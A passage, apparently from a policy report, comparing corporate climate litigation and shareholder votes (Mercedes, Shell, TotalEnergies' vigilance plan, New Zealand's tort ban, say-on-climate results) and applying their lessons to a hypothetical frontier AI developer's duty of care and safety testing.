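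The claimants wanted Mercedes to stop selling combustion-engine cars after October 2030 unless it could ensure that the cars added no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. They wanted sales to stop earlier if the cars it had sold since 2022 had already emitted 516 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. By their figures, Mercedes had 2.71% of world car sales in 2019, and cars produced 7.42% of the world's carbon dioxide. Multiplied together, these give Mercedes roughly 0.2% of global emissions. This is an estimate of its cars' contribution and does not establish how fast the company must cut emissions.

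The court found that German law sets a carbon budget for the country but does not divide it among sectors, let alone companies. Dividing it was up to parliament, because it involves balancing many interests that a court cannot properly examine in a lawsuit between two parties.

The judges accepted that anyone who creates a danger must take the precautions that a prudent and reasonably cautious person would think necessary. Obeying the regulations is not always enough. But if a regulation addresses exactly the danger in question, and nothing about the individual case calls for further precautions, a court will not require them. Mercedes was complying with EU rules on car emissions, which refer expressly to the Paris Agreement and ban new combustion-engine cars only from 2035.

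The directors had also asked for broader orders, such as one requiring Mercedes to limit its car sales in line with the Paris temperature goals. The court rejected these as too vague to enforce. Even if Mercedes stopped selling combustion-engine cars at once, it could not be sure of complying, because meeting the goals also depends on everyone else's emissions.

In another fallback claim, the plaintiffs asked the court to make Mercedes write and carry out a plan for reaching net zero. The judges found no such duty in existing law. They contrasted this with Article 22, which they described as not yet transposed into national law, although the directive that deleted it had entered into force five days earlier.

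Lawyers disagree about how broadly the rulings apply. Linklaters concludes that setting limits for individual companies is a matter for lawmakers, though it accepts that differently structured claims remain possible. ECCHR, a human rights legal organisation in Berlin, says the rulings affect only claims about future restrictions on freedom. It also disputes that the EU car rules settle the matter, because those rules limit average emissions per car rather than a manufacturer's total, so a company that sells more cars can comply and still emit more.

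The narrower reading is right about the failed claim, which did not allege direct damage to anyone's health or property. But the court's objection to dividing a national emissions budget in a civil lawsuit would apply to almost any request for a company-wide percentage cut. De Jong and Reiff think the judges were too cautious, because civil courts must decide disputes between parties even when the consequences are political. They cite a court in Zug, Switzerland, that rejected the cement maker Holcim's argument that a claim for emissions cuts belonged in politics.

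### Milieudefensie's second case against Shell

In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a new case asking a court to stop Shell from drilling new oil and gas fields. A judge can check compliance with such an order without calculating Shell's share of a global emissions cut, and Shell could not comply merely by reselling less fuel. The claimants would still have to explain why the duty of care rules out all new fields rather than allowing a few.

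The new case still involves targets, because it also seeks an order for Shell to cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050. That again raises the problem of which percentage would apply to Shell. The law firm Loyens & Loeff sees the case as part of a wider shift from abstract outcomes to specific, preventive conduct.

### New Zealand's ban on climate tort claims

New Zealand's Parliament acted before its courts could decide whether companies owed such a duty. Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, had sued the dairy company Fonterra and five other emitters. His claims included public nuisance and a new tort of damage to the climate system. An appeal court struck out the case in 2021, but the Supreme Court revived it in 2024, and the trial was due to begin in April 2027, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Climate change tort law change*.

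On 18 August 2026 New Zealand's Parliament voted 67 to 53 to bar courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions. The ban covers current and future cases, according to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*. It includes scope 3 emissions, according to Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change-related torts*.

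In *Government Brings Certainty To Climate Change Tort Law*, a statement published by Scoop, the government argued that it should manage climate policy nationally, not through "piece-meal litigation in the courts". It also promised businesses certainty. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that lobbying material sent before the law was introduced made a similar argument and included a draft amendment.

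The government's point about national policy resembles the German court's view that lawmakers should divide the burden. But New Zealand removed the tort claims without assigning individual companies a share of the cuts. The law does give companies certainty that they are not liable in tort for their emissions. The EU also cited legal uncertainty when it deleted Article 22, so a duty that judges develop may be no safer from repeal than one that lawmakers write.

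### What could replace the percentage for frontier AI

None of these rulings concerns AI, so applying them to AI means extrapolating. Suppose a court held that Halvard AI owed the public a duty of care and had to decide what the company must do. No law sets a worldwide limit on catastrophic AI risk, so the court would have no total to divide among developers. Its task would be easier than in a climate case in one respect, because a single Halvard model could help someone make a pathogen, while Varden's emissions do their harm in combination with everyone else's. The court could ask what precautions that model needed, much as it would with an open cellar hatch.

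The court would then need to know how much a precaution reduces the risk. Say another 200 hours of testing would cost Halvard $2 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 billion. If the tests reduce the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, they prevent $10 million of expected harm and are clearly worth doing. If they reduce it by one in ten thousand, they prevent only $1 million, less than the tests would cost. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so a court that insisted on scientific consensus would again be unable to decide.

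Halvard's own safety framework is one possible substitute. If the company had promised 500 hours of testing, it would struggle to argue that 500 hours was unreasonable. But a weak framework might protect the company, just as Shell's own target helped it defeat the claim over scopes 1 and 2.

A court could instead compare Halvard with other developers. This is probably the most workable standard, because judges can hear evidence about what rivals do. It would expose a developer that was much less careful than the rest, but it would not help if the whole industry were careless.

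Halvard might respond that it had complied with SB 53. Under the German court's reasoning, that defence would be weaker than Mercedes's, because the EU car rules set emission limits and a date for ending sales, while SB 53 sets no level of safety that a court could treat as the lawmakers' decision on how much care is enough.

The wording of an order would also matter, because an order to "keep catastrophic risk acceptably low" would be too vague, much like the orders that the German judges refused. A court could enforce an order such as "Do not release this model until outside experts have tested its filters for 500 hours", provided it could justify requiring 500 hours.

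Even a well-drafted order might come too late. The first Shell case began in 2019 and should end in 2027, only three years before the deadline the claimants wanted. In eight years Halvard would have replaced the disputed model many times. A court could act much faster if a statute already specified what a plan must contain.

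## How a French court reviewed a statutory plan: TotalEnergies

France has had a law since 2017 that specifies what a plan must contain and lets outsiders enforce it in court. On 25 June 2026 the Paris Judicial Court applied it to the climate risks of the oil and gas company TotalEnergies. This is the closest any court has come to testing an enforceable corporate plan for a global risk. The judges found the plan incomplete and ordered the company to add what was missing, but they postponed deciding whether the plan's measures are good enough.

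### The 2017 vigilance law

French lawmakers wrote the law with the 2013 Rana Plaza disaster in mind, when a building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, many of whom made clothes for international brands. The law covers French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting those at their subsidiaries. If Varden Steel were French, its 10,000 employees would be just enough for the law to cover it.

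An English translation of the ruling, the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), quotes the statute in full. A company must "draw up and effectively implement" a vigilance plan, with reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan has to cover harm that results from the activities of the company, its subsidiaries, and its regular suppliers and subcontractors. It has five required parts:

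1. a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
2. regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
3. appropriate measures to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a system for collecting warnings, set up in consultation with trade unions;
5. a way to monitor the measures and assess whether they work.

The company must publish the plan and a report on its implementation. Unlike Article 22, the law sets no climate goal and requires no dated targets.

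No regulator supervises these plans, but anyone with a sufficient interest can send the company a formal notice to comply. If the company has not complied within three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, with a penalty for each day of delay. This right is much broader than under California's SB 53, where only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

### Seven years from notice to judgment

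TotalEnergies published its first vigilance plan in March 2018. Campaign groups and local authorities complained that it ignored climate change. The company replied that the law did not cover climate change but agreed to address the subject anyway. Its next plan included its scope 1 and 2 emissions. The campaigners wanted scope 3 as well. They sent a formal notice in June 2019 and sued in January 2020.

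The parties then spent more than four years arguing about which court should hear the case and who could bring it. In 2023 a judge ruled the claims inadmissible. An appeal court partly reversed that decision in June 2024 and let four associations and the City of Paris continue. TotalEnergies had published six plans by the main hearing in February 2026, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *A hot summer for climate due diligence* (2026). The court examined the latest, for 2024. A statute that named the court and the eligible claimants could have avoided much of this delay.

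Beyond a better document, the claimants mainly wanted TotalEnergies to take measures in line with a 1.5 °C pathway from the IPCC. The company would have had to cut its oil production, or the emissions linked to it, by 37% by 2030 and 87% by 2050 compared with 2010. It would also have had to drop new oil and gas fields that had not received a final investment decision. One fallback request was for emissions targets at five-year intervals up to 2050, with details of the actions and investment behind them. This request is very close to the contents of Article 22, although the judgment does not compare them.

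### Whether the law covers climate change

TotalEnergies argued that climate change is a global problem with many causes and does not result from one company's activities. The public prosecutor, who joined the case, agreed that the law did not extend to climate change.

The court disagreed. The statute does not define "the environment", so the judges looked at the parliamentary record, which mentions the Paris climate conference, and at the OECD guidelines for multinational companies that had inspired the law. They concluded that the term includes the climate. They added that the law places on a company an obligation of means to take preventive action on the serious risks to which it contributes, but does not make it responsible for all warming since the Industrial Revolution.

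TotalEnergies also pointed out that the EU had covered climate plans separately in Article 22 and was about to delete it. The court replied that the deletion left the directive's other due diligence duties intact, and that the "harmful emissions" those duties cover undeniably include greenhouse gases. The French original, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Décision du 25 Juin 2026* (2026), describes the deletion as planned, although it had taken effect three months earlier. The mistake probably makes no difference, because the ruling rests on French law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive covers, so other courts may find the Paris judges' reading persuasive but don't have to follow it.

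### Whether customers' emissions result from the company's activities

In 2024, TotalEnergies' scope 1 and 2 emissions came to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its scope 3 emissions to 342 million. The plan's climate measures left out scope 3, which was about 91% of the total. The company said these emissions belonged to its customers, over whom it had no control.

The court asked how strong the causal link was between producing the fuel and the emissions from burning it. It found that extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it, wherever and whenever that happens. TotalEnergies had also acknowledged that it could influence customers' emissions through its investments and the mix of energy it sells. *TotalEnergies* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a two-part test of a causal link and an ability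 to influence emissions.

TotalEnergies also argued that counting these emissions would do nothing to reduce them. The appeal judges in The Hague had a similar doubt about an order against Shell. The argument has less force against a risk map, because a company can record a risk it contributes to without proof that the risk would fall if it stopped. It may matter more when the court considers measures, since it is hard to call a measure reasonable if it would achieve nothing.

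The test would probably give a different result for Varden's customers, because a steel beam emits nothing once it is in place. Emissions from Varden's regular ore and coal suppliers are easier to include, since the statute names suppliers.

The judgment does not concern AI, but AI developers also face the question of responsibility for what customers do. Of the two parts of the test, the causal link is weaker for Halvard AI than for an oil company, because hardly any of its users would try to make a pathogen, while people burn nearly all the oil sold. Halvard's influence is stronger, because it can block requests and close accounts, whereas an oil company cannot stop a motorist from driving. Most of this argument is unnecessary under SB 53, which lists expert-level help with weapons among the risks it covers.

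### Why the plan was incomplete

Having decided that scope 3 emissions were among the company's risks, the court found the plan incomplete. The risk map is the first required part of the plan and determines the others. TotalEnergies' map left out scope 3, and the plan contained no measures to reduce or monitor those emissions.

The claimants did not need to estimate the missing emissions themselves, because TotalEnergies had reported its scope 3 figures since 2016. Its vigilance plan referred readers to those figures in another part of the annual report. The court treated sustainability reporting as a separate obligation that did not narrow the vigilance law. *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, advises companies to keep their plans, reports and public commitments consistent, because the court used TotalEnergies' own disclosures against it.

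Gaps in an AI framework may be harder to prove. If Halvard's published test results showed that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, but its framework covered only pathogens, the omission would be obvious. If Halvard had never tested the model for hacking, a claimant would first have to show that the risk existed.

### What the court may review and what it may not order

In paragraphs 215 to 222 of the judgment, the court set the limits of its power, taking a position between those of the two parties. The claimants wanted judges to choose measures for the company. TotalEnergies wanted them to check only that the plan was complete, arguing that they could not assess whether its measures were adequate.

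The court held that the statute gives judges no power to order specific measures, because parliament left that choice to the company. But the company must include "appropriate measures" in its plan, and a court can enforce that obligation. Judges review whether the plan contains reasonable, concrete and consistent measures tailored to the risk map, and whether the company effectively implements them (paragraph 218).

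The court has not yet applied these words to any measure, but Varden can illustrate how they might work. Suppose its map lists the ten million tonnes of carbon dioxide from its blast furnaces:

- If its only measure is climate training for staff, the measure is not tailored to the risk.
- If it promises to "explore low-carbon options", the measure is not concrete.
- If it promises lower emissions while building a fifth coal-fired furnace, the plan is not consistent.
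- If it will close one furnace in 2040, the measure is concrete and addresses the risk, so the dispute is about whether closing one furnace that late is reasonable.

A judge could decide the first three without much climate expertise. The last is as hard as deciding whether a 30% cut was Varden's best effort under Article 22.

The court also refused to set a target. It called the 1.5 °C limit an important benchmark, but said states had set it for the global average temperature. The Paris judges based their refusal on the statute's division of labour, whereas the judges in the Shell appeal relied on a lack of scientific consensus. Better climate science alone would therefore not change the Paris court's answer.

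The order was modest. TotalEnergies has six months from formal service of the judgment to add scope 3 emissions to its risk map, along with measures of its own choosing to address them. The claimants had asked for a penalty of 0.01% of average annual turnover for each day of delay, which would be €400,000 for Varden, but the court imposed none. It ordered the company to pay each of the five claimants €20,000 towards their legal costs.

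### The postponed question of adequacy

The court could not review scope 3 measures that did not yet exist, so it kept the case open. It scheduled a hearing before the pre-trial judge for 21 January 2027, according to its press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026). Pre-trial judges prepare cases for decision, so a ruling on the measures may come much later.

On the day of the judgment, TotalEnergies (2026) said it would supplement the plan, notably by drawing on its existing sustainability report. That report describes how the company helps customers reduce emissions by selling more electricity and biofuels. The company aims to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 25% between 2015 and 2030, and had cut it by 18% by the end of 2025. But it expects its scope 3 emissions to rise 17% by 2030, from 342 million tonnes to about 400 million. The court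 may therefore have to decide whether measures are "appropriate" when the risk they address is growing. If it accepts the existing material without further scrutiny, six years of litigation will mainly have changed where that material appears in the company's annual report.

In *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (Columbia Law School, 2026), Maria Antonia Tigre sees two possible approaches for the court. It might check the measures against the statute without prescribing volumes or dates. Or it might find that it cannot assess the measures without comparing them with recognised climate pathways, which would bring the case much closer to the dispute over Shell's 45% reduction.

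The first approach fits the judgment better, but rejecting a plan may in practice amount to setting a target. If a court rejected a 5% cut from Varden, then rejected 15% and accepted 30%, it would in effect have set a minimum. A court can use a pathway as evidence without setting a minimum. The Paris judges themselves noted that nobody disputed that the company's scope 1 and 2 measures were in line with the EU's 2030 goal and a net-zero scenario from the International Energy Agency.

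Notre Affaire à Tous' *Victory* (2026), a statement from one of the claimants, says the court could order additional measures if the new ones are insufficient. Under the vigilance law, the court could only order TotalEnergies to come up with better ones. Article 1252 of the Civil Code may let the court go further, because it allows courts to order reasonable measures to prevent ecological damage. The judges postponed that claim too, until they know what the company will do.

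Commentators disagree about how much the court achieved. Alessandra Lehmen's *Mapping the Future* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls the ruling an "architecture" that other countries could copy if the next stage produces a meaningful assessment of the measures. Marta Torre-Schaub's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) agrees that the ruling strengthens the law but finds the judges reluctant to spell out a full framework of corporate climate responsibility. The court's delay is easy to defend so far, because the plan had no scope 3 measures to assess. The charge of reluctance would be stronger if the court avoided the question again when it had a complete plan to review.

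If a court first checks whether a plan is complete, it can correct an obvious omission without deciding how fast an oil company should change. But the company can carry on as before in the meantime. If courts reviewed AI risk plans in the same order, Halvard could release a dangerous model while it rewrote its risk map, unless the law barred the release until the review was over.

### The appeal

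On 27 July, TotalEnergies (2026) announced that it would appeal. It argues that the vigilance law does not cover climate change or customers' activities, and warns that the ruling's logic would make defence, aircraft and car companies control how customers use their products. The appeal does not suspend the order, because the court made it immediately enforceable. An appeal court could still grant a stay, but there were no reports of one by early December 2026. The six months will end on 25 December at the earliest.

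The appeal limits what we can infer from the judgment. If the Paris Court of Appeal accepts the company's first argument, the climate claim under the vigilance law fails, however incomplete the plan was. That court has already overturned much of one ruling in this case, in the claimants' favour. For now, the judgment is good evidence that a court can find a serious gap in a statutory plan and order the company to fill it, but it is not evidence that judges can assess whether a plan is adequate or that such an order reduces emissions. The judgment also did not test the duty to carry out a plan, because the dispute was about what TotalEnergies had left out of its plan.

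## Shareholder lawsuits and votes on climate plans

The campaigners who sued TotalEnergies over its climate plan needed a special statute to do so, but shareholders can challenge a plan under ordinary company law by suing the directors or voting against the plan at the annual meeting. A campaign group tried to sue Shell's directors in England in 2023 and failed at the first stage. Votes are much more common, and boards nearly always win them.

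### The claim against Shell's directors

If directors breach their duties and harm a company, the right to sue them belongs to the company. But the board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors are rarely willing to bring a claim against themselves. English law therefore allows a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any compensation goes to the company.

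The shareholder needs the court's permission to continue the claim. Under the Companies Act 2006, a judge first checks whether the shareholder's own evidence makes a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if nobody answered it. If it doesn't, the claim ends.

The charity ClientEarth brought a derivative claim against Shell's 11 directors as a holder of 27 shares in the company. ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) describes it as the first such claim anywhere seeking to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk. ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires directors to do what they believe in good faith will best promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole, taking into account the long term and the environment, among other things. Section 174 requires reasonable care,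 skill and diligence.

ClientEarth argued that Shell's board had no credible way of meeting its goal of net zero by 2050. Shell planned to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030. For the products it sells, which cause most of its emissions, its only 2030 target was a 20% cut in emissions intensity. It was also building 27 large oil and gas projects. ClientEarth said these could lose their value as the world turned away from fossil fuels, at the shareholders' expense. It wanted the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties and order them to adopt a lawful climate strategy and comply with the 2021 Dutch judgment against Shell.

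### Why the judge refused permission

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the High Court judge, Trower (2023), dismissed ClientEarth's application in May 2023 without a hearing, and again in July after one. ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's approach. Its main evidence was a long statement by one of its own lawyers, who said he had no expertise in climate science, oil price forecasting or accounting. Trower gave the lawyer's opinions very little weight. He also found that there was no universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets. ClientEarth had looked only at climate risk and had not explained how the directors had gone wrong in weighing it against their other considerations.

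Trower found the requested order too imprecise to enforce, and the German judges said the same about some of the claims against Mercedes-Benz. He also saw no purpose in a declaration, because shareholders can criticise directors by voting at the general meeting.

He also doubted that ClientEarth was acting in good faith in the legal sense. He accepted that the charity sincerely believed its claim would benefit Shell, but inferred from its tiny holding that it would not have sued without a policy agenda of its own. Investors who backed the claim held about 0.17% of Shell's shares, while 80% of the votes cast at Shell's 2022 meeting had supported its progress report on the strategy.

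The Court of Appeal refused ClientEarth permission to appeal in November 2023, which ended the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *ClientEarth v. Shell's Board of Directors*. The High Court had ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs, although a company that takes part at this early stage normally pays its own.

In *ClientEarth v Shell*, Carnwath (2024), a former Supreme Court judge, finds nearly all of this unpersuasive. He argues that the directors had already weighed climate risk against their other concerns when they adopted the net-zero goal. ClientEarth was therefore asking the court only to decide whether they had credible policies for reaching that goal, not to choose a strategy. He also argues that Shell could have lacked any credible method even though there is no single accepted one. Carnwath adds that lawyers routinely assemble the facts when someone challenges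 a public authority's decision, and that a declaration would have put the board under strong pressure to act.

He is convincing about the declaration, and about the basic facts, since pointing out that a target is missing doesn't require expertise in climate science. His argument about the directors' choice is weaker. Adopting a goal for 2050 doesn't settle how much profit a board will give up by 2030, because there are many ways to reach a goal that far away.

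### What a stronger claim would need

Suppose a government offers Varden Steel a €300 million grant if the company orders its electric furnaces by 2030. The directors publicly accept but never ask a supplier for a price, and the company loses the grant. A pension fund that owns 5% of Varden sues the directors for the €300 million.

This claim avoids most of ClientEarth's difficulties. The fund has a large financial stake, the promise has a near-term deadline, and the company has lost a definite sum. The judge would need to decide only whether careful directors would have let the grant lapse, without choosing a climate pathway. The fund might still fail, because the court must refuse permission if the company has authorised or ratified what the directors did.

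Without the grant, however, the claim fails. In the earlier example, the furnaces left Varden €500 million worse off. If the directors quietly drop that plan, they save the company money, and a shareholder suing on its behalf cannot show a loss. A derivative claim may help to enforce a plan that pays for itself, but it is poorly suited to enforcing one that mainly protects other people, which is where a plan duty is most needed.

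A legal obligation on the company does not necessarily solve this. The 2021 Dutch order was still in force when ClientEarth sued. Trower held that English law gives directors no separate duty to their company to make it obey a foreign court, so he assessed the directors' response to the order under sections 172 and 174, like their other decisions.

### Say-on-climate votes

Trower's suggestion that unhappy shareholders should vote was realistic at Shell, which had asked them to vote on its strategy in 2021. In a "say-on-climate" vote, a company asks its shareholders to approve its climate plan or its progress on it. The Children's Investment Fund, a British hedge fund, first championed the idea, according to the investment data firm MSCI. Most of these votes are advisory, so a company that loses one does not have to change its plan.

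The counts in the table come from *Bilan Say on Climate 2025* (2025) by FIR, a French forum for responsible investors. FIR found a single vote in 2020. The support figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the advisory firm SquareWell, as reported by Board Agenda, and the later ones come from FIR.

| Year | Votes worldwide | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 93% |
| 2022 | 49 | 86% |
| 2023 | 27 | 89.3% |
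| 2024 | 27 | 87.6% |
| 2025 (to 1 September) | 26 | 89.8% |

Other counts differ slightly. *Climate on the Proxy Ballot* (2026), by ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts the number in the low 30s for each of the last three years. It also reports that support fell a little in 2025, to 87.7%, whereas FIR reports a rise. FIR attributes the rise to the absence of TotalEnergies, Shell and Repsol, three oil companies where support averaged only 72.5% in 2024. Without them, FIR's 2024 average would have been about 89.5%, so support at the other companies hardly changed.

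Few companies are now starting to hold shareholder votes on their climate plans. In 2022, 79% of the companies holding a vote were doing so for the first time, according to MSCI's *Is Say-on-Climate Losing Steam?* (2024). The share fell to 37% in 2023, and ISS counted only four newcomers in 2025. Support is probably high partly because a board that expects to lose can usually choose not to hold a vote. In 2026, the French electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric won 98% support for its plan, according to *Schneider Electric SE* by PRI, a UN-backed investor network. More than 99% of Schneider's emissions are scope 3, mostly from the use of its products.

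### Woodside's two defeats in all but name and in fact

In 2022, Woodside Energy, an Australian oil and gas producer, narrowly won its first shareholder vote on its climate report, with 49% of votes against. PRI says the objections included a lack of tangible scope 3 targets and too much reliance on carbon offsets. The chair said no when asked whether shareholders could vote again in 2023.

Woodside's shareholders used other votes instead. At the 2023 meeting, almost 35% opposed the director Ian Macfarlane, according to ACCR (2025), an Australian shareholder campaign group. In 2024, 58% rejected Woodside's next climate plan, which ISS says was the first that any company's shareholders had voted down. Almost 17% voted against re-electing the chair that year.

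Woodside made real concessions on some points that investors had raised, though the votes may not have been the only cause. In April 2026 HESTA (2026), an Australian pension fund, acknowledged that the company had improved its climate disclosure and relied less on carbon credits. But HESTA was still concerned about Woodside's focus on expanding its oil and gas business, which was the part of its strategy that mattered most for emissions and which the company kept.

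### Whether votes track the quality of plans

FIR and its partners scored 19 of the European plans that went to a vote in 2025. Their criteria included emissions targets, planned actions, investment, executive pay and promises of future votes. The plans met 49% of FIR's recommendations on average, while European votes averaged 90.9% support.

Société Foncière Lyonnaise, a Paris property company, received 100% support for a plan that scored 35%, the second-lowest mark. Its parent company already owned nearly all the shares, so the result does not show what independent investors thought. Barclays is a better example of shareholders approving a plan that outsiders criticised. Its climate strategy passed with 80.8% support in 2022, although the campaign group ShareAction judged it to be out of line with the Paris Agreement.

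Such figures are good evidence that shareholders approve plans that specialists consider mediocre. Because they are only two averages, they don't show whether better plans get more votes. Testing that would require comparing each plan's score with its level of support, allowing for industry and ownership. The low support for the three oil companies suggests that investors are somewhat selective, but they may be reacting to the industry more than to the plan.

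Large investors account for much of the shareholder support for climate plans. Stewart (2024), in *Say-on-Climate Votes*, reviewed 87 resolutions over three years for the research firm Morningstar and found average support of 89%. The largest shareholders backed nearly all of the resolutions.

### Discipline or cover for the board

The argument for these votes is that they make a board explain its climate plan and show it how many shareholders object. *Cast Your Vote on Climate* (2024), published by the corporate governance research network ECGI, considers them a useful way to compare what companies and investors want. But it warns that shareholders may reject a plan for being too ambitious, which would give the company a mandate to scale it back. A 58% vote against a plan does not show how many of those investors wanted faster emissions cuts and how many wanted none.

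Approval can also protect the board. ShareAction reports that Glass Lewis, another voting adviser, is concerned that directors could answer accusations of greenwashing by pointing out that shareholders had approved the plan. Something similar happened in the Shell case, where Trower said that a court deciding whether to let the claim continue would have to pay particular attention to the votes for Shell's strategy. The investors who approved the strategy in 2021 and 2022 had made it harder to challenge in court, perhaps without meaning to.

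PRI advises investors to put proven methods first, such as talking to management, filing their own proposals and voting on directors. Binding resolutions are stronger still. In April 2026, BP's board asked shareholders to retire two climate disclosure requirements that shareholders had approved earlier. The proposal needed 75% of the vote and got about 47%, according to Quartz (2026). BP therefore remained bound by requirements its management wanted to drop, which an advisory vote could not have achieved.

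Even so, these duties required disclosure, not emissions cuts. Some of the opposition may also have had little to do with climate. Shareholders rejected a proposal to allow online-only meetings by about the same margin, and more than 18% opposed the new chair, which Ferman (2026) calls a clear rebuke in *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*.

A say-on-climate vote is a weak substitute for an adequacy review. It can show that a large share of investors dislike a plan, but there is no agreed standard for judging the plan, and the board usually decides whether to hold a vote.

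### Who could vote or sue at an AI developer

Outside shareholders have even less power at the leading AI developers than at Shell. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed companies whose founders hold special shares with ten votes each. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 60% at Meta. A proposal on AI risk that Zuckerberg opposed would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

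Investors have only partial control, or none, over who sits on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the shares appoints the company's directors. Anthropic created a trust to choose a majority of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. An investor could not replace either board just by buying ordinary shares, whether privately or on a stock market. The foundation and the trust could demand a stricter safety framework more effectively than any shareholder vote could, but outsiders have no obvious way to make them do so.

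Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. On paper, this duty suits catastrophic risk better than section 172 does. However, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A campaign group with 27 shares would fall below this threshold and could not sue on its own.

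American shareholders who want to file proposals on AI risk also face a difficult period for such proposals. ISS found that average support for shareholder climate proposals fell from 18.3% in 2023 to 12.1% in 2025. By June 2026, none of that season's environmental, social and governance proposals had passed, and proposals favouring action on these issues averaged about 13% support (Mayer Brown, 2026). Investors are filing fewer environmental and social proposals (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission has stopped advising on whether a company may leave a proposal off the ballot, and activists have sued companies over exclusions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*).

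More votes would not help if shareholders wanted the developer to take the risk. Suppose Halvard AI is worth $100 billion and can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before it finishes testing. The model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders can lose only their $100 billion, so their expected loss is $10 million, less than the $50 million they would gain from the early release. The expected damage to everyone else is $100 million, twice that gain.

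A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies should see it differently. If half of the $1 trillion fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned 1% of Halvard and 1% of the rest would gain $500,000 from the release and lose an expected $600,000. It should vote for more testing, but only by a narrow margin and only if it accepts the one-in-ten-thousand estimate. The climate record gives little reason to expect funds to vote this way. Big asset managers also own shares across the whole economy, and they have approved almost every climate plan that companies have put to a vote.

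## Whether climate plans are credible and whether mandates change conduct

Shareholders have approved nearly all the climate plans they have voted on. The organisations that score plans in detail are much stricter, and on some of their tests hardly any company passes.

Even a good score doesn't show that a company will carry out its plan. Economists test whether a legal duty changes conduct by comparing companies under the duty with companies outside it. Such comparisons have found that pollution fell under both duties to plan and duties to publish, though by amounts that are hard to estimate.

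### Four audits of climate plans

The nonprofit CDP collects environmental data from companies by questionnaire and checks their transition plans against 23 indicators, on subjects such as board oversight, targets, financial planning and suppliers. CDP's *Climate Transition Plans* reports that 32% of the companies that responded in 2025 had a plan, and that CDP considers fewer than 1% of those plans credible. That is at most about 0.3% of all respondents. In an earlier round, 81 of 18,600 companies, or 0.4%, covered all 21 indicators CDP then used, according to Reuters' *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP*. More companies now have plans, but the share that pass the full test has probably not risen.

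The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, scores about 2,000 large listed companies from Level 0 to Level 5. Companies at Level 3, the most common score, take climate change into account in their operational decisions. The Level 5 criteria cover whether a company's plan contains "defined, quantified and financed actions" for reaching net zero (TPI Centre, *Raising the Bar*, 2023). In December 2025, 27% of companies were at Level 4 or 5 (TPI Centre, *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026*, 2025). But a company can reach Level 5 without meeting all of its criteria, and the chair of TPI, the investor initiative behind the scores, noted in September 2025 that no company met them all.

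Net Zero Tracker, which follows the targets of governments and large companies, counted 1,246 listed companies with net-zero targets in its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, published in November 2026. Most had some plan for reaching their target, but only 11% met all of Net Zero Tracker's seven minimum criteria, up from 7%, or 90 companies, a year earlier in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*.

The NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, two environmental organisations, read far fewer plans much more closely for their Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor. Researchers spend days comparing a company's annual reports, press releases and CDP answers. None of the 20 companies in the 2025 edition earned even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor*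 (2026) reports that none of the 55 companies assessed over four editions has received the top rating, "high integrity".

| Rater | Companies in the count | Test | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDP, 2025 | Respondents that have a plan | Credible on CDP's indicators | Under 1% |
| TPI Centre, 2025 | About 2,000 large listed companies | Level 4 or 5 | 27% |
| TPI, 2025 | Large listed companies | All Level 5 criteria | None |
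| Net Zero Tracker, 2026 | 1,246 listed companies with net-zero targets | Has an implementation plan | 78% |
| Net Zero Tracker, 2026 | The same 1,246 | All seven minimum criteria | 11% |
| Carbon Market Watch and NewClimate, 2025 | 20 multinationals | Middle grade or better | None |

### Why the pass rates differ so much

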